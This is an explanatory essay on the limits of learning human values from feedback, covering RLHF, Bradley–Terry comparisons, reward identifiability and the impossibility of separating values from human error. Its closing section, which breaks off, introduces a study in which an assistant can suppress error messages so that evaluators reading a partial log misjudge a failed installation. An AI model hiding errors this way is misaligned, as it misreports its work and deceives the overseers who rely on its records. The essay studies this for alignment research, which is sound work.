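# Information-theoretic limits on specifying and learning human values from feedback

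## What does it mean to learn human values from feedback?

Reward learning means using evidence that people provide to infer a numerical account of what they want. The evidence can be comparisons between two outputs, ratings, demonstrations or written instructions. Developers of AI systems rely on it because nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer or a tactful letter, but most people can say which of two attempts is better. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became prominent with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one of several training stages, alongside training on example answers and training on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

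Feedback is limited evidence of human values because people answer a finite number of questions, make mistakes, and may give answers that fit more than one account of what they want. Collecting more answers removes some of this uncertainty, but some remains no matter how many answers people give. Distinguishing the two kinds requires a few definitions from reinforcement learning, the statistics of choice, and information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy lines.

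### An assistant with two replies

Suppose someone pastes a job application letter into an assistant and asks for an opinion. One possible reply (A) is warm praise. Another (B) is the same praise plus a warning that the second paragraph names the wrong company.

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each outcome or response, and researchers use it to stand for what people want. Say that for this applicant r(A) = 1 and r(B) = 2. A policy is a rule for what the system does in each situation, possibly at random. A policy that sends B seven times in ten earns 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 on average, while the best policy always sends B and earns 2. The difference, 0.3, is the regret: the true reward lost by acting as one did and not in the best possible way. Writing J(π) for the average reward of a policy π,

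regret(π) = max J − J(π)

where the maximum runs over all policies. Longer tasks need a little more machinery. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, attach a reward to each step (a situation, an action and the situation that follows) and score a policy by the expected sum, with later steps counting for less. RLHF for language models usually treats the whole reply as a single action, so the sum has one term.

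The developers do not know r, and the usual RLHF pipeline is a way of working around that. They start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They show people pairs of its replies, record which reply each person picks, and fit a reward model, a network that takes in a request and a reply and puts out a number. Then they train the policy to produce replies with high numbers, subject to a penalty for moving far from the model they started with:

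maximise E[r̂(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the request, y the reply, r̂ the fitted reward model and π₀ the starting model. D is the KL divergence, defined below, and β sets its weight. The penalty is there because r̂ only approximates r, and does so poorly for replies unlike those that people judged. Lambert reports that OpenAI built the reward model for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, from 33,000 prompts and used 31,000 in the final step.

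Training raises a policy's score under the fitted reward r̂, but regret depends on r. A policy can therefore get the highest possible score under r̂ and still write the applicant a letter that names the wrong company.

### From rewards to picks

Fitting a reward model to people's picks requires some assumption about how picks arise from rewards. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

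P(B chosen over A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

With the applicant's numbers, the gap is 1, and the formula gives B a 73% chance. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Developers then look for the reward model under which the recorded picks are most probable. Economists have long used the same formula, called the logit model, to study consumers and workers. It is also the two-option case of Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its expected utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes Boltzmann rationality as the most common model of noisy choice in AI alignment.

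The formula assumes that each reply has a single number, which is the same for everyone who compares replies. Only the gap between two numbers matters, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. The gap also determines the error rate, so the formula assumes that people seldom choose the worse reply when the other is much better. That last assumption is convenient but often false, since some of the worst flaws in a reply are the hardest to see.

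*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists other violations, including cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different quality decides each comparison, and annotators whose preferences differ. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) reports agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three well-known RLHF projects, some between annotators and some between annotators and researchers. Coin flips would give 50%. The standard pipeline treats all of that disagreement as noise around one shared reward.

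### How much a single answer carries

Information theory puts a size on such evidence, in bits. Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity X is before anyone looks at it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A choice with a 73% probability of being B has an entropy of 0.84 bits, so it is nearly as unpredictable as the coin flip.

Mutual information is the amount by which seeing one quantity Y reduces uncertainty about another:

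I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Suppose the developers think it equally likely that the applicant values B one point above A or A one point above B, and have ruled out everything else. Their uncertainty is 1 bit. One pick reduces it to 0.84 bits, so the pick provides only 0.16 bits of information. They therefore need at least seven picks to settle a yes-or-no question, and in practice more, because later picks partly repeat what earlier ones revealed.

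Channel capacity is the most information that a noisy source can carry per use, taken over every way of spreading the odds across the possible messages:

C = max I(X; Y), over all distributions p(x)

In the example, even odds maximise the information conveyed, so the capacity is also 0.16 bits. A choice between two options carries at most 1 bit, so a million choices carry at most a million bits, or about 125 kilobytes. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models the human judge as a two-stage channel, from what the person wants to the judgement they form, and then from that judgement to the answer they give. It treats limited human thinking capacity as often the tighter constraint. In this model, a better rating form does little to help an annotator who has not worked out which reply is better.

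KL divergence measures how easily one can tell a distribution P from a distribution Q by looking at samples from P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

The KL divergence is zero exactly when the two distributions coincide. For the two possibilities above it is 0.67 bits per pick, and it adds up over independent picks, so enough picks will eventually distinguish them. The applicant's rewards of 1 and 2 lead to the same picks as rewards of 6 and 7, so the divergence between them is zero, even after a million answers. In the pipeline, the same quantity serves as the penalty that holds the policy near its starting model, and developers also minimise it when they fit the reward model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a text on generative models, notes that the standard loss is equivalent to the KL divergence between people's recorded picks and the predicted ones.

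Bits measure uncertainty, not importance, so a bit about the applicant's taste in punctuation counts as much as a bit about whether they want to be told about errors.

### Three ways to end up with the wrong reward

Sometimes several reward functions fit even unlimited data. If every long reply in the collected pairs contains a warning and no short one does, a reward for warnings and a reward for length predict the same choices. More of the same data cannot distinguish these rewards, but a different comparison might, such as a short reply with a warning against a long reply that offers only praise. Researchers call a reward function identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, and partially identifiable if such data would only narrow it to a set of alternatives. Some of the alternatives are harmless, such as those that differ by an added constant or by potential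 shaping, which adds value along a path and later takes it back without changing the ranking of policies.

A more familiar problem is having too little data or data that is too noisy. If three people judge the applicant's pair and each picks B with probability 73%, the majority picks the worse reply about 18% of the time. With 25 people, this falls below 1%. More data does fix this problem, but the amount needed can be large. Lower bounds are proofs of the minimum amount that any possible method needs.

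The remaining danger is misspecification, where people give feedback differently from how the learner assumes they do. If hurried annotators overlook the company's name and pick A and B equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit will give the two replies equal rewards. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) highlights this confusion between replies that are close in value and replies whose difference is hidden. Casper and colleagues give a starker example, in which one type of option is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Another type seems worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the other 60%, when the evaluator overlooks its value. The evaluator therefore prefers the option worth 1 in 60% of comparisons, although the other is worth more on average. More data does not correct this error and may do harm, since it makes the learner surer of a wrong conclusion.

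Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity from misspecification and expect neither to disappear entirely outside very narrow domains. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart from the feedback alone. An even split between replies A and B might mean that they are equally good, that too few people have answered, or that no one read the replies in full.

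A simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) shows that more data helps with some of these problems but not others. A simulated worker trades wages against amenities such as a short commute, and compares pairs of career histories according to the Bradley–Terry model. A learner that knew the form of the worker's utility and had to estimate only one weight reached 99.9% of the best achievable value after 25 comparisons. A neural network with about 1,200 parameters needed 5,000 comparisons to reach the same level. A third learner, which treated all jobs as having the same amenities, stayed at 91% regardless of the number of comparisons. Its error was about the form of the reward, whereas misspecification as defined here is about how people answer, but performance should level off in either case. The simulation also makes learning easier than it would be in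 practice, because the simulated worker follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly and no real annotator does.

### What counts as success

How much this matters depends on what the learned reward is for, and discussions of "learning human values" often conflate several aims. One may want to recover the reward function itself, or only to rank policies correctly, or to choose one good action.

If we add a reply C, an unrequested rewrite of the whole letter, with a true reward of 0, the true rewards are A = 1, B = 2 and C = 0. A learner that estimates A = 1, B = 9 and C = 0 ranks the replies correctly but has not recovered the reward, and it can misrank policies. A policy that always sends A earns 1 under both the true and the learned rewards. A policy that sends B 40% of the time and C otherwise earns an average of 0.8 under the true rewards but 3.6 under the learned ones, so the learner wrongly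 ranks it above the first. The learner still ranks B highest among the replies, however, so always sending B incurs no regret.

Recovering the reward is thus the most demanding of these aims, and choosing one good action is the least demanding. Skalse and colleagues count a learned reward as good enough for a given use if it leads to the same result as the true reward would. They point out that identifying the reward uniquely is often unnecessary. Skalse and Abate add that a reward that misdescribes an expert's intentions can be enough for a system that only has to imitate the expert, but not for someone who wants to know what a person actually values.

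However, a reward that meets the modest aim for one set of options may fail on another. Suppose the learner had settled on A = 0, B = 2, C = 1. It still sends B and has no regret. But if B becomes unavailable, it sends C, the unwanted rewrite, when it should have sent A, the praise.

### Is there a reward function to find?

Each of these aims assumes that a true reward function exists, which is contested. The classical support for this assumption is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that a person whose choices under risk satisfy certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of a single numerical function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people do not satisfy such conditions and that rationality does not require them to. In their view, people construct preferences out of reasons and values, and some values have no common scale. The applicant may care about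 both candour and encouragement without a fixed rate of exchange between them, but scoring each reply with a single number imposes one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trades, and elsewhere align systems with agreed standards for the role a system plays. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also objects to developers substituting preferences for values. Even Lambert, whose book teaches the method, grants that modelling preferences at best compresses something with many dimensions into one number.

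The objection is serious, but studying the limits is still worthwhile. Most of the mathematical results assume that people's values have this form and describe what a learner could then find out. If someone's values don't have this form, learning them is a harder problem, or a different one.

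## Which reward functions fit even unlimited feedback?

Suppose a true reward function exists, and the learner knows exactly how people turn it into answers and has unlimited answers to learn from. Small samples and misspecification are then no longer a problem, so if the learner still cannot determine something about the reward function, the reason is a limit of the feedback itself.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this question to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone watching an optimal controller can work out the cost function behind its decisions. AI researchers took up the question as inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem and pointed out that too many reward functions fit the same behaviour.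 For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. As Skalse and Abate recount, Ng and Russell described the full set of solutions for the case where the demonstrator acts optimally and the reward depends only on the current state.

### Sorting rewards into groups

Skalse and colleagues gave a more general treatment in 2023. They describe each kind of feedback as a function f, which takes in a reward function and puts out the data that people with that reward would produce, such as a policy or a list of choice probabilities. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if

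f(R₁) = f(R₂)

With unlimited data, the learner sees f(R) exactly for the true reward R. It can therefore find the group of reward functions that share this value, but it can't tell from the data which of them is R.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the job applicant's rewards of 1 for plain praise and 2 for praise with a warning are in the same group as rewards of 6 and 7. Rewards of 1 and 4 are in a different group, because people would then choose the warning more often. But if people never made mistakes, all three reward functions would be in the same group, because people would choose the warning every time.

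One kind of feedback is at least as informative as another if each of its groups of indistinguishable reward functions fits inside one of the other's groups. Nothing a learner computes from the data can split these groups.

### Changes that the data can miss

An easy way to describe a group is to list the changes one can make to a reward function without leaving it. The best known is potential shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every situation or "state" s, with zero wherever the task ends. The new reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ is

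R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the number by which each step of delay multiplies later rewards.

Take a path that leads from point A to point B and then ends. The first step earns 0, the second earns 1, and γ is 0.9. Now give B a potential of 5 and leave the others at zero:

- A to B: 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5
- B to the end: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4

The return from A, meaning the discounted sum of rewards along the path, was 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and is now 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9. Someone looking at each new reward separately would conclude that B is the prize and finishing is a punishment, although the return is unchanged. When there are choices to make, every course of action that starts from B loses exactly 5, so their ranking also stays the same.

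Another change matters when an action has uncertain results. Suppose the applicant sends the letter and has an even chance of an interview. A reward of 10 for an interview and 0 for a rejection averages 5. So does a reward of 0 for an interview and 10 for a rejection, which describes a person who wants to be rejected. While the odds remain even, the two rewards give every policy the same expected score. Skalse and colleagues call this redistribution over successor states, in which reward moves between an action's possible results without changing the average. It cannot arise if the reward depends only on the state and the action, as many models assume. It becomes dangerous if the odds change, for example in a new environment.

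Another change is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The remaining changes alter the rewards of steps that can never happen, either because the environment rules them out (impossible steps) or because no path from a starting point leads to them (unreachable steps).

For tasks with finitely many states and actions, Skalse and colleagues prove the following.

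| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that remain possible |
|---|---|
| The full policy of a perfect demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| The full policy of a noisily rational demonstrator | Potential shaping; redistribution over successor states |
| Noisy comparisons of path fragments of any length | Changes to impossible steps only |
| Noisy comparisons of whole paths from a starting point | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting points; changes to unreachable steps |
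| Noiseless comparisons of path fragments | Positive scaling, and in some tasks much more; changes to impossible steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole paths | At least positive scaling and everything that noisy comparisons of whole paths leave open |

### Demonstrations

The result for perfect demonstrators assumes that they take every optimal action at least some of the time. An action that never appears must then be worse than those that do, which excludes the reward of zero for everything. A great deal remains, however. One can pick any number Ψ(s) as the value of each state and then choose rewards that satisfy

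E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the optimal actions and for no others. The suboptimal actions may fall short by any margin at all. A person who always walks to work and never drives has shown which they prefer, but not whether they would drive if it rained. If the learner sees only the paths that the demonstrator takes, and not what they would do elsewhere, the rewards off those paths are almost free. They only have to be low enough that leaving the path never pays.

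Demonstrators who make mistakes tell the learner more. Under Boltzmann rationality, an action's probability falls exponentially with its regret d(s, a), the long-run reward lost by taking it once and acting perfectly afterwards. The learner can reverse this relation:

d(s, a) = (1/κ) ln(π(best | s) / π(a | s))

Here π gives the probability of each action and κ measures how consistent the demonstrator is. If someone walks on 73% of days and drives on 27%, and κ is 1, then driving gives them about 1 unit less reward than walking. The learner has to know κ already, because doubling κ and halving the difference in reward would produce the same behavior.

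Knowing the regret of every action is still not the same as knowing the reward. Cao and colleagues show exactly what is missing, for a similar demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. Choose any function v over states, and exactly one reward function both explains the policy and makes v(s) the total that the demonstrator expects from s onwards:

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

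where λ is the weight of the bonus. The last two terms are potential shaping with a potential of −v.

Counting gives the same answer. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward function has 40 numbers. The probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only three independent numbers per state, or 30 in total. That leaves 10 degrees of freedom in the reward function, one for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result beyond finite tasks. It again finds that the reward function is determined only up to potential shaping, and up to changes in the reward for cases the demonstrator has no chance of encountering.

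Demonstrations therefore fail to separate immediate reward from future reward. Somebody who works late every night may enjoy the work or may be counting on a promotion. An algorithm that returns a single reward function has to choose between such explanations, often without its users noticing. Cao and colleagues observe that a popular family of methods, based on maximum entropy, in effect treats v as constant and so assumes that the demonstrator is short-sighted. They also prove that further demonstrations of the same reward, under a different discount factor or in a sufficiently different environment, can determine that reward up to a constant.

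### Comparisons can nearly identify the reward

It would be easy to conclude that human feedback never determines a reward function, but this is false. Skalse and colleagues consider a judge who compares fragments of paths, of any length, and who picks according to their returns with Bradley–Terry noise. The fragments may start anywhere, and one of them may be empty, which means that nothing happens and the return is zero. If p is the probability that the judge picks a single step over the empty fragment, then with κ equal to 1

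R(s, a, s′) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Asking such a question often enough reveals the reward of one step. Doing this for every possible step reveals the whole reward function, including its scale and zero point.

In the example of the path from A to B, the step from B to the end is worth 1 under the original reward, so the judge picks it over nothing 73% of the time. Under the shaped reward, the step is worth −4, and the judge picks it less than 2% of the time. No demonstration in this environment could distinguish the two rewards, but a handful of the judge's answers to this comparison can.

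The result depends on asking the judge about fragments of paths. If the judge sees only whole paths from A, both rewards give a return of 0.9 and the ambiguity remains. It would remain even if the judge reported the exact return of every path instead of comparing paths, because a total does not determine how much each step contributed.

It is also unclear whether anyone could answer the questions about fragments in the way the theorem requires. The judge has to say whether moving from B to the end is better than nothing happening, while ignoring everything before and after. A chess player asked to rate a single move in this way would surely think about the position it leads to. The theorem shows that comparisons can contain enough information to identify a reward, but it doesn't show that people's actual comparisons contain that information.

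### Why mistakes are informative

Noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones because the judge's error rate depends on how much better one reply is than the other. A Bradley–Terry judge picks the better reply 52% of the time if it is better by 0.1, and virtually always if it is better by 10. A judge who never errs picks it every time in both cases, so the learner finds out only the order of the replies.

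Sometimes the order alone determines more about the reward function. Skalse and colleagues construct a task with two actions worth 1 and 1 + γ, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, taking the first action twice is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, the same as taking the second action once. A perfect judge would report a tie, which fixes the ratio between the two rewards. One could not count on such coincidences in most practical tasks.

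Without the strength of preferences, a learner can be unable to tell which action is best. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with even odds of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is better because it is worth 0.5 on average. If the prize is 9 instead of 11, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the safe option is better. A noiseless judge who compares outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both versions, so the learner cannot tell whether to gamble. Asking the judge to compare gambles rather than their outcomes would help. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless preferences between gambles over whole paths determine the reward function except for positive scaling, potential shaping with equal potential at the starting points, and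 changes to unreachable steps.

All of this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. If people pick one reply 73% of the time and another 95% of the time against the same alternative, the Bradley–Terry model implies that the second preference is about 3.0 times as strong. If the noise instead follows a normal distribution, an equally respectable model dating back to the 1920s, the ratio is about 2.7. Unlimited data could in principle reveal which model is right, but the differences are small. If X beats Y 73% of the time and Y beats Z at the same rate, X should beat Z about 88% of the time under Bradley–Terry and 89% under the normal model, and it would take thousands of answers to distinguish the two.

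With a fixed noise distribution, comparisons determine the reward up to an added constant. If the learner doesn't know how noisy people are, comparisons no longer determine the reward's scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that estimate both an average reward for each reply and the spread of opinion around it. In these models, people prefer the better of two replies 76% of the time when the average rewards differ by 1 and each has a spread of 1, and also when they differ by 10 and each has a spread of 10.

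Fang and colleagues recover the scale by adding labels for whether a reply clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If the bars are at 0 and 1, and 84% of people put a reply above the low bar and 50% put it above the high one, then a normal distribution of scores must have an average of 1 and a spread of 1. The method improved results on four datasets in which annotators disagree. However, Fang and colleagues built these labels from the scores of other reward models and of language models acting as judges, so the recovered scale belongs to those models, not to the people whose preferences are at issue.

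### Replies to the same prompt

The people who provide feedback for language models compare replies to the same prompt, not arbitrary fragments. Even unlimited comparisons therefore determine only the differences in reward between replies to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the added constant that cancels out of every comparison can differ from prompt to prompt. The book advises against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

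Rawat works through a small case in which a manager decides whether to keep or replace an engine. The method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO still implies a reward for each reply y to a prompt x:

β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

This equals the original reward minus a quantity that depends only on the prompt and cancels out of every comparison. In Rawat's example, the engine's mileage serves as the prompt, and β is 0.5.

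| Mileage | Action | Original reward | Reward implied by DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Under both rewards, keeping the engine scores 1.5 higher than replacing it at low mileage and 0.7 higher at high mileage. But keeping a low-mileage engine scores far higher than keeping a high-mileage one under the original reward, and lower under the implied reward. This reversal does no harm to a system that only has to choose an action for a given engine, but it would mislead anyone who used the scores to decide which of two engines is in better shape, or used similar scores to flag all replies below some cut-off as bad.

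Feedback can also leave the relative rewards of replies to the same prompt undetermined. If annotators compare two short replies with each other and two long replies with each other, but never a short one with a long one, the rewards of both short replies can rise or fall by the same amount without changing the predictions for any comparison the annotators made. *ResponseRank* (2025) states that, for a fixed list of items, a chain of comparisons has to connect them all to rule this out. Reward models for language do not treat replies as separate items, and they fill in the missing comparison by extrapolating from features that the replies share. The resulting difference in reward between the short and long pairs comes from the design of the network, not from the annotators' choices.

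In the cases so far, at least one reward function fits the feedback, but sometimes none does. Unlimited comparisons reveal, for each pair of replies that people compared, the probability that one is preferred to the other. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce these probabilities only if each reply can be assigned a positive number so that the odds for every pair equal the ratio of its two numbers. A cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each 73% of the time, violates this condition. Fitting a reward model then yields the closest approximation as measured by KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. All three replies get the same reward if the three pairs appear equally often, but if one pair dominates, the fit follows that pair.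 The "preferences" that the model learns therefore depend partly on which comparisons the developers chose to collect.

Pukdee and colleagues also describe a case in which comparisons determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt but the result says little about human values. Developers sometimes create comparisons artificially, by taking every winning reply from a good generator and every losing reply from a bad one. If the two generators write independently, the Bradley–Terry reward for a reply is

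r(x, y) = ln(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x))

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the good and the bad generator produce it. The reward measures how typical a reply is of one generator as opposed to the other. If the good generator happens to use more bullet points, then bullet points earn reward.

### If people judge decisions and not totals

Knox and colleagues reach a less favourable result for comparisons than Skalse and colleagues do, even though they set a weaker requirement. They count a model of preferences as identifiable if unlimited comparisons determine which policies are optimal, even if the reward function remains uncertain. Their result is less favourable because they only allow comparisons between fragments of equal length, which is the usual practice.

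If a robot in a maze loses 1 point for every step until it reaches the exit, a 3-step route scores −3 and a 10-step route scores −10, so the robot should leave as quickly as possible. Adding 2 to the reward for each step makes the short route score 3 and the long one 10, and the best policy is then never to leave. A judge who compares two fragments of two steps each would give the same answer under either reward, because both totals rise by 4 and their difference stays the same. Even unlimited comparisons of this kind cannot show whether the reward favors escaping or staying inside.

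Comparisons with an empty fragment would resolve the ambiguity, because its total reward is zero whatever the constant. A judge could then say whether a step in the maze is better or worse than nothing. The constant would also be harmless if the task never ended, because adding it would then be potential shaping with the same potential everywhere. But many tasks end when the system succeeds or fails. Knox and colleagues report that methods based on summed reward performed catastrophically badly in such tasks until they added a workaround. They suggest that this may be one reason why researchers so often make every attempt the same length.

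A similar problem arises with the discount factor, γ, when each fragment consists of one step, as in RLHF for language models. Comparisons of single steps don't determine how much to discount later ones. Two units of reward ten steps from now are worth 0.70 units today if γ is 0.9 and 1.81 if it is 0.99, so whether they are better than 1 unit now depends on γ. A system needs to know γ to plan a long conversation, though not to pick a single reply.

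Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a fragment by its regret and not by its total. They give the example of two short clips of a speeding car. In one, the car heads for a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total, because only the scrape costs anything so far, but most people would surely prefer the second. In the regret model, the probability of preferring fragment σ₁ to fragment σ₂ is

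P(σ₁ over σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))))

where the regret of a fragment is the sum of d(s, a) over its steps. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind always determine the set of optimal policies. A fragment has zero regret if every action in it is optimal and positive regret otherwise, so the fragments that rank highest contain all the optimal actions and no others. The proof works even if the judge never makes a mistake, and even if the learner does not know the discount factor.

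Comparisons based on regret give reliable information about what to do, but less information about the reward than comparisons based on totals can give. Skalse and colleagues show that potential shaping and redistribution over successor states leave the regret of every action unchanged, so regret-based comparisons cannot rule out either, just as noisy demonstrations cannot. Comparisons based on totals can rule out both if they include fragments of every length.

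Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by asking paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare short trips by a delivery vehicle on a grid with coins, roadblocks and sheep. The regret model predicted their choices better than the model based on totals, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies. This evidence comes from one simple game, in which a person can see the best route at a glance. The regret model assumes that people recognise a good decision when they see one, and Knox and colleagues accept that this will hold less well where the judges have less expertise.

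## Can values be told apart from human error and limited knowledge?

The results so far assume that the learner knows how people turn their rewards into choices. In practice, nobody fully knows this. People procrastinate, overlook things and misjudge risks, and a system meant to do better has to work out which of their choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) conclude in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to identify these mistakes.

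### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair. One half is a reward function R. The other is a "planner" p, a rule that takes in a reward function and puts out a policy, and that contains all of the person's skill, biases and bad habits. A pair fits the person's policy π if

p(R) = π

The learner is assumed to know the person's policy, π, perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, which makes the learner's task as easy as possible.

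A woman smokes every day and says she would like to stop. Most people would say that she values her health more than cigarettes but gives in to cravings. At least three other combinations of values and ways of making decisions fit her behaviour exactly as well.

| Reward | Planner | What a system maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Health counts for more than cigarettes | Gives in to cravings | Help her stop |
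| 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Keep her doing what she does now |
| −1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Steer her away from everything she does now |
| 0 for everything | Follows fixed habits regardless of reward | Anything at all |

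In fact every reward function fits every policy. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward it receives and always puts out π. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show how bad the consequences can be. Whatever policy π′ the system adopts, some reward function that fits the evidence gives it at least half of the largest regret possible:

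max over R of regret(π′, R) ≥ ½ · max over π″ and R of regret(π″, R)

When the learner knows how a person plans, watching that person in new environments can remove much of the ambiguity that demonstrations leave. It does not help here, because the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that facts about what is never imply what ought to be.

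### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of the object. A million nines are simple because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits are complex because the program has to contain nearly all of them.

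The argument then has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a fitting pair can compute the policy by applying p to R. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for the policy with a few extra lines, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few lines also suffice to build each of the three odd pairs from the policy. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be.
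3. The sensible pair has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is and when it operates, which should make it longer.

The first two steps are proved for any programming language in which operations such as reversing the sign of a reward are short. (A designer could create a language that gives the sensible pair the shortest name, but only by already knowing the answer.) The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to how much detail a full account of human bias would need. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affect what people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that philosophers have looked for a simple account of rationality for thousands of years without success.

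These are good reasons to think that the sensible pair is complicated, but weaker reasons to think that it is more complicated than the shortest program for the behaviour, as the conjecture requires. If the smoker's brain weighs health against cravings, the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour might do the same, and the odd pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one.

Simplicity still gives little protection against getting her values backwards. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of any reward it receives and then proceeds as p would. Then

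(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The two minus signs change the length of the program by at most a small constant, and observing more of her behaviour cannot increase that difference. A learner that relies on simplicity therefore has very little reason to conclude that she wants to be healthy and sometimes fails rather than that she wants to be ill and is bad at it.

The implications are less clear for machine learning, where developers discourage complexity with cruder penalties. In his introduction to Armstrong's informal version, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, though he thinks it suggests that other penalties would fail too.

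### What extra assumptions can do

The theorem leaves open whether a learner could succeed with some assumptions about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and argue that people must share many of them, since we constantly judge each other's choices to be irrational and often agree on those judgments. When the smoker says that she wants to stop, her friends treat her statement as evidence of what she values. A learner without such assumptions could treat it only as more behavior, because the rule that people usually mean what they say about their wishes has to come from outside the data.

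People disagree about how much one has to assume. In the discussion below Armstrong's post, a reader argued that ordinary examples would mostly be enough, since someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich presumably did not want to stab himself. Armstrong agreed that a few obvious rules exclude the odd pairs, but replied that many wrong rewards would remain, and that excluding them all would amount to writing down the right one by hand. Neither had a proof. The reader's position seems reasonable for a narrow task, where a wrong reward would soon be noticed, but much less so for a system that acts on someone's behalf in unfamiliar situations.

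A realistic model of human error is one way to supply the assumptions. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes two earlier findings. Shah and others (2019) tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of many similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) showed that a learner that knows a demonstrator's type of irrationality can infer the reward better than it could from a perfect demonstrator, probably for the same reason that noisy comparisons are more informative than noiseless ones.

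### When evaluators see only part of what happened

A model of human error has to include what the person knew at the time. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who judge an AI system's work from a partial record, such as a log file. From the record o, the evaluator forms a belief B about what happened. Her choices between records follow the Bradley–Terry model, but they depend on B·G, the return she expects under that belief, instead of the true return G.

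In one of their examples, an assistant installs a software package and can suppress error messages. Suppose the true returns are as follows.

| | Errors visible | Errors suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeds | 6 | 4 |
| Installation fails | −5 | −7 |

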